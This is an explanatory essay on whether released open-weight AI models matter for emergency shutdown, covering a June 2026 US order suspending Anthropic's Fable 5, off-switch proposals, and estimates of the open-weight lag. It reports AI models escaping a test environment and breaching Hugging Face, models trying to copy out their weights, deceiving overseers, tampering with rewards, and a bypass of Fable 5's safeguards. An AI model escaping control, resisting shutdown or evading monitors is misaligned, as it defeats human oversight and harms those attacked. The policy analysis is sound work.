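# Does it matter that released AI models cannot be shut down, if they trail the most capable ones?

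## What an emergency halt can reach, and what it cannot

An emergency halt means stopping AI systems quickly because they are causing grave harm or are about to. A government might order one, or whoever controls the machines might cut the power. How likely a halt is to work depends on where the systems run and who holds them. That depends on whether the developer keeps a finished model on machines it controls or publishes it for anyone to download. Nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. Published models usually trail the most capable private ones, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much the lost ability to stop them matters.

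### Weights, training and inference

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, calls these strengths weights. A large model has billions of them. The weights and a description of how the units connect make up the entire model, and they fit in a set of files that can be copied like any others.

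Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs the network on an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and needs much less computing power. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer uses the weights to compute an answer to each request.

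An emergency halt can restrict training, post-training or inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the ability to restrict each one as a separate capacity, since a ban on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, and the authorities would have to stop inference on it instead.

A closed model runs only on machines that its developer controls or contracts for, and users send it requests over the internet without access to the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. There are degrees of access in between, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the important boundary at the point where the weights become public. Until then, the developer can update safety filters, monitor use, revoke a customer's access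 or shut the model down entirely. Afterwards it can do none of this, because other people can copy, modify and host the files out of its sight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this irreversibility as one reason why countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models.

A closed model can also end up beyond the reach of an emergency halt if somebody steals its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

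### Halt capacity, three tasks and two durations

Halt capacity is the practical ability to carry out an emergency halt over a given set of systems, so a legal power that nobody can enforce adds nothing to it. It depends heavily on which systems are in the set. A government might have almost complete halt capacity over one domestic company's hosted models, a fair amount over everything in the country's large data centers, and close to none over a model file that people in a hundred countries have saved to disk.

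A halt can also be partial. Suppose an order stops 95% of the running copies of a model within a week. That may be enough if the danger comes from many careless users, but useless if it comes from one determined attacker whose copy is among the other 5%.

People use the word "halt" for at least three different tasks, and public weights affect each of them differently.

The narrowest task for an emergency halt is to stop one running system, such as an AI agent that is breaking into a hospital's network. In principle, public weights make little difference to this task, because the operator can cut off an agent in a known data center and the police can unplug one running on somebody's own computer. Finding the machine is harder. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system by its internet address, which could work if it has reached only a few data centers. If many copies are running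 on home computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), they think the search could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Public weights make such a spread more likely, since anyone who loses one machine can download the model again and run it on another.

Stopping every copy of one model is harder, and it is impossible once the weights are public. The developer of a closed model knows which of its own servers and which cloud companies hold the weights, so a few instructions can cover every copy. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds an open-weight model, and nobody could compile one. A government could still put pressure on the websites that distribute the files and the cloud companies that rent out machines to run them. For a very large model, that might end most of the use, but the copies on private disks would remain.

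The broadest task, stopping every system above some level of capability, is more demanding for the authorities than the other two. Someone has to measure capability and set a threshold, and the order has to bind every developer, in every country, whose model exceeds it. The halt fails if any open-weight model is above the threshold. But if the authorities can safely set the threshold above every model released so far, they only need to halt closed models, and the halt can go ahead.

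A halt is harder to maintain the longer it has to last. A halt of days only requires that the machines stay off while people work out what went wrong, but a halt of years has to hold while the technology changes. Closed developers everywhere would have to stay stopped, including those in countries that never supported the halt. People who hold a released model can also go on improving it. One method that takes few resources is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, which is why Barnett and colleagues worry about unmonitored hardware during a long halt.

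An open-weight model that is safe in the first week of a halt might be dangerous by the third year, because people could make it so in the meantime. Such models matter if the halt lasts for years, but if it lasts only days, the only open-weight models that matter are those that are already dangerous.

### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the US government caused one of the world's most capable models to be withdrawn within hours. On June 9, the American company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

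According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It was a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by the secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

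The order barred foreigners from using the models but did not require Anthropic to turn them off. However, it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The instrument was an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately and without the usual public rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. As Mayer Brown reports, Commerce relied on two provisions:

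- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department may place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, under which the bureau may demand a license where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, China and Russia among them.

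Both fit poorly. The second concerns particular countries, but Commerce applied it to every foreign person. A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same case from the wording of the regulations, which cover the release of technology, whereas a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required.

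It is also disputed whether there was an emergency. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, called the findings minor and said that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The episode is useful evidence about the capacity to halt a model whoever was right, because the mechanism would have been the same in a real emergency.

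On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations resume using Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and users got both models back on July 1, after nearly nineteen days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company could apply that fix for every Fable 5 user at once.

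The halt was possible because every request to Fable 5 went through machines belonging to Anthropic or to the few cloud companies that sold access to it. One letter to Anthropic was enough to halt access for what the company described as hundreds of millions of people. The order's legal basis was shaky and Anthropic objected to it, but the company still complied the same evening.

If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people all over the world would have had copies by Friday evening, and could have run them without sending Anthropic a request it could refuse. Lutnick could have forbidden further distribution from American websites, but the copies already on other people's disks would have kept working, without the new classifier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes the same point: "an export control only works on something that lives in one place." The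 regulations might not have applied either. Harvard Law Review raises, as a possible defense for Anthropic, an exception for software already in wide circulation, which would presumably apply with more force to a file that anyone may take.

The government ended nearly all use of one model for a few weeks. The reported terms did not prevent Anthropic's American staff from running it internally. The government did not try to stop every system of similar capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found that it completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* advised assuming that rival frontier models were no more than a few months behind.

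The order could not reach open-weight models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Moonshot published a coding version under a permissive license in the week of the ban, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer adds that none of this proves the models match Mythos.

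The order may also have made future orders less effective. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects the reactions of European politicians, many of whom concluded that their countries needed AI that Washington could not shut off. A later American halt will cover less to the extent that they get it.

### The off switch in two papers from 2025

Anthropic's customers lost access through an improvised use of export law. A year earlier, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had asked what an arrangement designed for an emergency halt would need. They start from the expectation that AI development on its present course will end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction.

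Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define an Off Switch as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" required to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide. They distinguish it from the Halt, the moratorium that would follow if somebody used the switch. Building an Off Switch does not commit anybody to a Halt, and they argue that people who doubt the extinction risk should still want the option, for use against terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control the switch.

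They divide a halt into stages. Acute risk mitigation deals with the immediate emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A short-term pause of months to years then gives time to negotiate, and a long-term moratorium could last for decades. By this standard, the June order was only part of an off switch. It was not tied to a capability threshold, involved no agreement with any other country, and did not cover other companies' models.

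Their later paper with Abecassis uses the term "coordinated halt" for a halt to dangerous AI activities. The paper is mostly a catalog of about three dozen technical measures, such as tracking chips, inspecting data centers and monitoring chip factories. It assesses how ready each measure is and which of five plans for a halt would need it. The measures include limits on open release. The proposal covers models with high-risk capabilities, so it might well not affect most of what developers publish today.

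Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems in data centers, but they are unsure whether a system that has spread widely across personal computers could be shut down at all. The last resorts they list for further research are cutting off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic-pulse weapons and pervasive cyber weapons. A less drastic option is to monitor or restrict consumer computers. They hope to exempt these computers from a halt, but do not expect to be able to if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They rate the technology for controlling consumer machines as low in readiness, whereas limiting open release faces no technological hurdle. On their account, a government that does not limit open release early may have to resort to more intrusive measures later.

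Barnett and Scher add that if the models in circulation can help with AI research, more groups can do frontier work themselves, so a coordinated pause has to bind more parties.

This reasoning concerns only what a switch can physically reach, so it doesn't depend on the authors' view of extinction. They acknowledge that how much proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible is an open research question. They also suggest one possible test for whether a model should stay unpublished: whether the world could still implement the switch if that model were public. They do not say which models would fail this test.

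Some argue that being unable to shut down released models matters little, because an AI emergency would come from the most capable systems, which run in data centers that can be shut down. Others argue that released models trail those systems by only months, so shutting down the data centers would delay an emergency by only months.

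## The argument that emergencies begin with the most capable systems

People who are relaxed about released models expect frontier models, the most capable at a given time, to become dangerous first. They expect somebody to shut those models down before anything equally capable is available to download.

Two terms help to state this exactly. The danger level is the level of capability at which an AI system could cause an emergency, either because someone misuses it or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The frontier-first argument then has four premises:

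1. The first system to reach the danger level is a frontier model.
2. That model runs in data centers that its developer or a government can shut down.
3. No released model has reached the danger level by then.
4. People notice the danger, disclose it and act on it before released models catch up.

If all of this is true, being unable to halt trailing models matters little, because the authorities can reach every dangerous system. But besides halting the frontier model, somebody also has to prevent the release of open-weight models that match it, or prepare the world for them.

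Whether released models are still below the danger level at that point is mainly a matter of measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of released ones on prominent benchmarks. The rest of the argument depends more on how developers, thieves and governments behave.

### Where the argument comes from

Andrew Dickson (2025) describes this argument, and argues against it, in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*. In August 2024 he spent a week at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, talking to people who work on AI control (methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned). He asked several of them why the field focused almost entirely on models inside the leading companies when powerful open-weight models were already spreading. Most were much less worried about open-weight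 models. The most common reason was that closed models would stay far enough ahead that any loss of control would appear first inside a company, and the gap would then give the world time to react.

Dickson calls this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem", and he thinks some version of it is the majority view. His impression is weak evidence about a whole field, since it comes from a week of conversations and he disagrees with what he heard. His summary is still useful because it includes an easily missed step in the argument, that once researchers saw serious risks, the companies would collectively stop publishing weights or somebody would force them to stop.

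The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, reaches a similar conclusion from two cases. In the first, which is the present situation, nobody knows how to align AI, so the big companies don't have it under control and hobbyists with open-weight models aren't undoing any such control. In the second, the companies have learned to align their own models. Open-weight models would still be dangerous because anyone can retrain them, but Alexander puts the closed frontier about six months ahead, which would give the aligned closed models time to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. He expects defenders to keep the advantage afterward.

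In Alexander's second case, nobody halts the frontier models, because they are defending against the threat. Someone who relies on an emergency halt can use his six-month figure but can't also assume that the frontier models will provide the defense, because the halt would stop them.

In *Twitter thread on open-source AI* (July 31, 2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered the worry that misaligned open-weight models will go rogue and spread by themselves across the internet. He took rogue AI seriously but thought such models wouldn't gain much power this way. He was more concerned about power grabs by AI systems deployed inside influential institutions, and he expected most of the important developments to keep involving closed models.

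Ngo gives no reasons for the claim about power, but it is plausible. A model running on scattered, hijacked computers has limited computing power, and anyone who finds it will want to remove it. An AI system inside a ministry or a large company gets money, machines and trust from its position. But the claim covers only some emergencies. A model can help somebody make a pathogen without gaining any power itself, and Ngo himself worries about a country like North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people.

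The lag may also have shrunk since Ngo wrote. He said that in 2024 open-weight models trailed by a year or two, which he considered ideal because it gave the world time to evaluate the big risks and prepare. If Alexander's estimate is right, they now trail by only six months.

### The first dangerous system and the first emergency

If danger depends only on general capability, a frontier model will almost by definition be the first to reach the danger level. The events of summer 2026 are also consistent with this argument. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in an interview his office reproduced in August that advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks of other companies (Office of Rep.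 Ted Lieu, 2026).

The premise could fail in at least three ways. First, an open-weight model might be at the frontier, or so close that the lag hardly matters. Dickson's example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering. A commenter on another of Dickson's posts pointed out that developers everywhere had copied this technique within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000. If the advance that takes models over the danger level is as cheap to copy, closed developers might not keep it to themselves for long. Open-weight models have consistently trailed for years, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

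Danger may also depend on particular skills. Dickson (2026), in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, cites a study in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises concerns about both general-purpose language models and biological design tools, which are specialized models that could help somebody develop more harmful pathogens. Such a tool might be dangerous even if its general ability is far below the frontier, and a halt aimed at the most capable general models would not cover it.

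I think the most serious difficulty concerns precautions.

A frontier model could pass the danger level without causing an emergency, because its developer monitors it, restricts it and keeps some users out. When an open-weight model reaches the same level months later, some of the people who run it will take no precautions. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to try to "destroy humanity". It did no serious damage, but Dickson takes it as a sign that someone will eventually try anything an AI agent can do.

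So the first system capable of causing an emergency may well be closed, while the first actual emergency involves an open-weight one. This could happen in Alexander's second case, in which the closed models are aligned and the open-weight ones are dangerous. The premise is more likely to hold for emergencies that arise from misalignment, which might take a frontier developer by surprise, than for deliberate misuse, which a careful company can often block on its own servers.

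### Whether the model stays where someone can shut it down

The order of June 12, 2026, showed that a government could get a company to withdraw a frontier model within hours. A developer can also deactivate a model without a government order. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model, according to a reporter's notes reproduced in *AI #179 Part 2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

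This only works while the weights stay on machines the developer knows about. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its Llama model under a non-commercial license. Dickson recounts that a downloadable copy was on the message board 4chan within a week. He accepts that a similar leak would be less likely if regulators stopped companies from sharing weights with outsiders, but thieves have more to gain from today's models.

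Employees could also steal a model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for its most capable model. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the company had loosened the ASL-3 requirements about a week earlier, so that they no longer covered theft by employees who had any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic described the change as minor. Greenblatt was unsure whether it was, since outsiders didn't know what share of the staff had such access.

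A model might also copy itself to an outside server. Dickson cites tests from December 2024 in which researchers gave models goals and put them in situations that encouraged scheming. Some of the models tried to send what they believed were their own weights to another server. The settings were artificial, and a model that tries to escape in a test may be unable to do so in practice. The July 2026 breach is more worrying because the models did get out of their testing environment, though getting out is not the same as copying their weights out.

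One reply is that the thief still needs computing power to run the model. A commenter on Dickson's post draws on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. As the commenter reads it, the paper assumes that nobody can keep major states from building or stealing frontier AI, so attackers are limited by their computing power for inference. That limit would restrain anybody who wanted to run thousands of copies, but it would do much less to stop someone who wants instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors, which the commenter says takes only a trivial amount of computing power.

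A stolen frontier model is as capable as the frontier, so the lag in published models offers no protection against it. But if the thief keeps the weights private, a halt requires finding only one more holder, whereas a published model has an unknown number of holders. Theft therefore weakens the claim that frontier models can always be halted, but it doesn't show that publishing weights adds no risk.

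On July 23, 2026, Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would legally require developers to be able to shut down their models. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

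The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) limits the duty to companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Mowshowitz supports the bill but notes that a new model would start out uncovered because it has no revenue from the year before. Under the same wording, a model still in internal testing would presumably be uncovered too, and the danger may first appear during that testing. The secretary could change these definitions by rule.

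Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Mowshowitz thinks a leading developer could easily afford that if it otherwise could not serve its model, so the government would have to rely on court orders or on other powers, such as the export controls it used in June.

### Whether anyone acts before released models catch up

Most of Dickson's criticism concerns what happens after a company finds something alarming. He argues that the company may not disclose it, nobody has agreed what would count as a serious warning, other developers may keep publishing weights, and governments haven't committed to stopping them.

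Dickson argues that the leading companies have become more secretive and more interested in profit since 2020 or 2021. He thought Anthropic's safety policy probably contained the strongest disclosure commitments in the industry, but it promised evaluation summaries only for deployed models, not for those under development. If a company discovers a danger while it is still testing a model, the world has longer to prepare before open-weight models catch up, but only if the company tells somebody.

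Some dangers become public without the developer disclosing them. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) then promised a technical report and brought in outside organizations to check its account and assess the models' behavior. Five days is short compared with a six-month lag, but the models had attacked another company, which had already told the police and the public. If a test revealed a dangerous capability without harming anyone, no victim could report it.

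Reporting laws are the obvious remedy. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Mowshowitz describes another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as a federal version of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with reports on incidents and on the risks of models that companies use internally. Reports on internal models would address Dickson's worry about models under development more directly than incident reports would, but they would still depend on companies to look for the danger and describe it honestly.

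Even if a company discloses what it has found, other people may not agree that it is serious. By early 2025, researchers had shown models deceiving their overseers in tests and tampering with the rewards used to train them. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered, and Dickson saw almost no concern among senior policymakers. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control and doubted in August 2024 that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to stop using it. Shlegeris had watched people disagree about what was in a California AI bill, which is a much easier question.

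The disputes of 2026 support this. In June the US government treated a way around Fable 5's safeguards as a national security matter. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop the deployment of essentially all new frontier models. Mowshowitz collected a range of reactions to the Hugging Face breach. Some people called it almost exactly what the pessimists had predicted, while others dismissed it as hype. David Manheim, whom he quotes, asked the doubters what kind of crime by an AI agent would be serious enough.

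The June order suggests a partial reply to Dickson. A government can act without expert agreement if one official has the authority and is convinced. But it may act on weak evidence or ignore strong evidence, depending on the official. In an opinion article, Lieu complained that in June Washington had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

His bill would supply a definition. A "covered incident" is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

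- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

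Most of these could happen well before a catastrophe, so the definition would allow early action. But the exception for testing is awkward, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, and lawyers could argue over whether they were still in a structured test after escaping it.

Alexander thinks that a superintelligent AI would try hard not to alarm people until it was ready to win, and that waiting for it to reveal itself would be folly. This is a problem for the frontier-first argument, which relies on people noticing the danger at the frontier. His six months of warning come from closed models that are already aligned and can report what they know. If the frontier model is the misaligned one, the people in charge might learn nothing during the lag. Mowshowitz is somewhat more hopeful about misuse. If the danger doesn't arrive too suddenly, he expects smaller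 disasters before a full loss of control, which would give people a chance to react. But he doubts that they will react in earnest until someone gets badly hurt.

Even a warning that is accepted helps only if it changes what other developers do. Dickson points to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who argued in 2024 that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can examine them. One developer who kept publishing models for this reason would be enough to undermine the warning, since a single published model of a given capability creates roughly the same risk of losing control as if every developer published one.

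Support for open weights was broad in the summer of 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a supporting letter dated July 24 and signed by 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI joined later. The companies argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Signing the letter did not commit them to publishing dangerous models, and some might well change their minds after a convincing warning. Four days after the letter's date, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

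It matters who would do the stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wants developers to deal with the risks before release. But his company does not publish its main models' weights. Chinese companies have become especially important providers of open-weight models, and an agreement among American companies would not bind them.

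That leaves governments to restrict open models, but Dickson notes that SB 1047, a California bill with what he considers modest provisions on them, met fierce opposition in 2024. Restrictions would also have to apply worldwide, since developers could otherwise move to a country without them. He compares the task to stopping film piracy, which decades of enforcement have failed to do. He thinks success might require severe penalties and extreme surveillance, which he does not support.

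Governments have since shown more willingness to intervene, but mainly against closed models. The Kill Switch Act doesn't cover open-weight models, which Mowshowitz says obviously cannot have a kill switch. The bill has also moved slowly. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. More than four months later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu still hoped to pass it before the new Congress took office. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, adds that President Trump had threatened to veto Democratic legislation if his party lost its majority, although AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

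The frontier-first argument works only if the total time needed to notice a danger, disclose it, agree that it is serious and restrict new releases is shorter than the open-weight lag. With Alexander's figure of six months, disclosure within days leaves plenty of room, and an executive order might take effect in hours. But a new law could take most of that time by itself, and a worldwide agreement would very probably take longer. The argument is therefore much more convincing if governments already have rules that apply to open-weight models when the warning comes.

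Stopping new releases might not be enough either, because people can get more capability out of an existing model through further training, better tools or better prompting (known as elicitation). One commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, published in July 2024. By February 2025 anyone could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model with about 1,000 worked examples, which had not been possible when Meta released it. The commenter concludes that regulators should judge models by measures such as the computing power used in training, since what people can get out of a published model will change and the release cannot be undone.

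### First at the frontier, but not only there

Even if a frontier model is always the first to reach the danger level, an open-weight model will reach it later unless something prevents it. If a frontier model reaches it in January and the lag is six months, an open-weight model reaches it in July. Halting the frontier model in January does nothing by itself to make the July model safe.

In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"*, Dickson (2025) criticizes three well-known scenarios of AI development over the next several years for overlooking open-source models. The best known, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between an American and a Chinese company to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Dickson found the term "open source" in it only once, in a remark about activists. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover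 Might Happen in 2 Years* doesn't mention the subject. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* does, but predicts that open models will fall further behind. In 2026 Dickson made the same complaint about Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

In the comments under the 2025 post, Dickson asked Kokotajlo why a rogue AI with the capabilities of a 2027 frontier model should be terrifying in 2027 but not even worth mentioning in 2028. If released models trailed the frontier by a year, people all over the world would by then be running models with the same capabilities, many of them without safeguards.

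Kokotajlo replied that his team had thought about this a little and that he wasn't confident. He agreed that some minor developer might release an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though the obvious risks might deter it. But by then, he said, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. They would probably discover any terrorist group using the open-weight model to build a biological weapon, and if they missed one, they would know how to limit the damage. When Dickson asked for evidence that a year's lag would make open models irrelevant, Kokotajlo said that it followed from how fast AI improves in the scenario. He had no survey of expert opinion and wouldn't have trusted one. *AI 2027* left all this out, he said, because his team had very little space.

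Dickson answered at greater length in 2026. He thinks Kokotajlo's reply implies that the United States would monitor most users of open models worldwide and intervene by force where necessary, though the scenario never mentions this. In his view, no country could do this alone without causing an international crisis, even if it had the technology. He also doubts the timing, because AI can already give some help with biological weapons, while the superintelligences that are supposed to prevent their use don't exist.

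Much of this disagreement depends on whether the level of capability that makes a model dangerous stays fixed. An AI system trying to seize power has to overcome whatever opposes it, so a model that could have succeeded in 2027 might have no chance a year later. This case best supports Kokotajlo and Alexander. For making a pathogen, the dangerous level depends less on what other AI systems can do. Better vaccines and detection would raise it, but only if somebody builds and distributes them. Otherwise, instructions that work in 2027 will still work in 2028.

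An emergency halt makes the reply harder to use, because Kokotajlo relies on frontier systems continuing to improve and working on defense. A halt would switch them off or stop them from improving. Dickson noticed a related problem in the branch of *AI 2027* in which developers slow down to make their models safe. Slowing down may reduce the risk of losing control of a frontier model, but it also gives people longer to misuse open-weight models before any superintelligence can stop them.

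## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Scott Alexander's estimate of six months is one of many. Estimates of the open-weight lag made in 2026 ranged from two months to ten, and those for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, ranged from two to eight. They differ mostly because people measured different things. The disagreement matters for the third premise of the frontier-first argument, that no released model has reached the danger level by the time a frontier model does.

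### Distance in time and distance in score

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a newly released open-weight model. If the open-weight model comes out on date *t* with score *s*, and a closed model first reached *s* on date *T(s)*, the lag is *t* − *T(s)*. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the lag is a horizontal distance.

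Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind Fable 5, the closed model it matched.

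The lag is therefore at a low point when an open-weight model is released. It then grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one, so the average lag over many days is longer than the lag at release.

The vertical gap is the difference in score on a single date. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind.

An open-weight model can be far behind the frontier in capability but only a short time behind it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has an index of cybersecurity ability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 on it in March 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. If an open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 just as Mythos Preview appeared, it would have trailed by eight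 points but only about a month. If another had matched Mythos Preview in October, it would have trailed by only six points but about six months.

The lag is the more useful number for an emergency halt, because it matters how long the world has before a released model is as dangerous as the one it just stopped. But measuring the lag back from an open-weight model can understate that time. Fable 5 came out on June 9. Of the open-weight models that Raschka names, the first to beat its score was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 148 days later. Measuring back from Kimi K3.1 Pro gives only 64 days, because it scored well above Fable 5 and level with Fable 5.1. For a halt at the level of Fable 5, the relevant figure would have been 148 days.

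### Estimates of general ability

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points below the leading model (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

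The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule for catching up. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled scores and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag was six months. The same data are therefore compatible with both Alexander's figure and Epoch's headline figure. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the lag had grown slightly.

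Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and champions open models, fitted trends to data from the evaluator METR. METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones.

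The 4.4 months matches the result of looking back along the closed models' trend to the date when they could handle tasks as long as open-weight models can now:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Open-weight models, at their own faster pace, would need less time than that to reach the current closed level:

3.9 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 3.1 months

Both fairly describe the same gap. The lag would shrink if the two doubling times held. But the trends may not last, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

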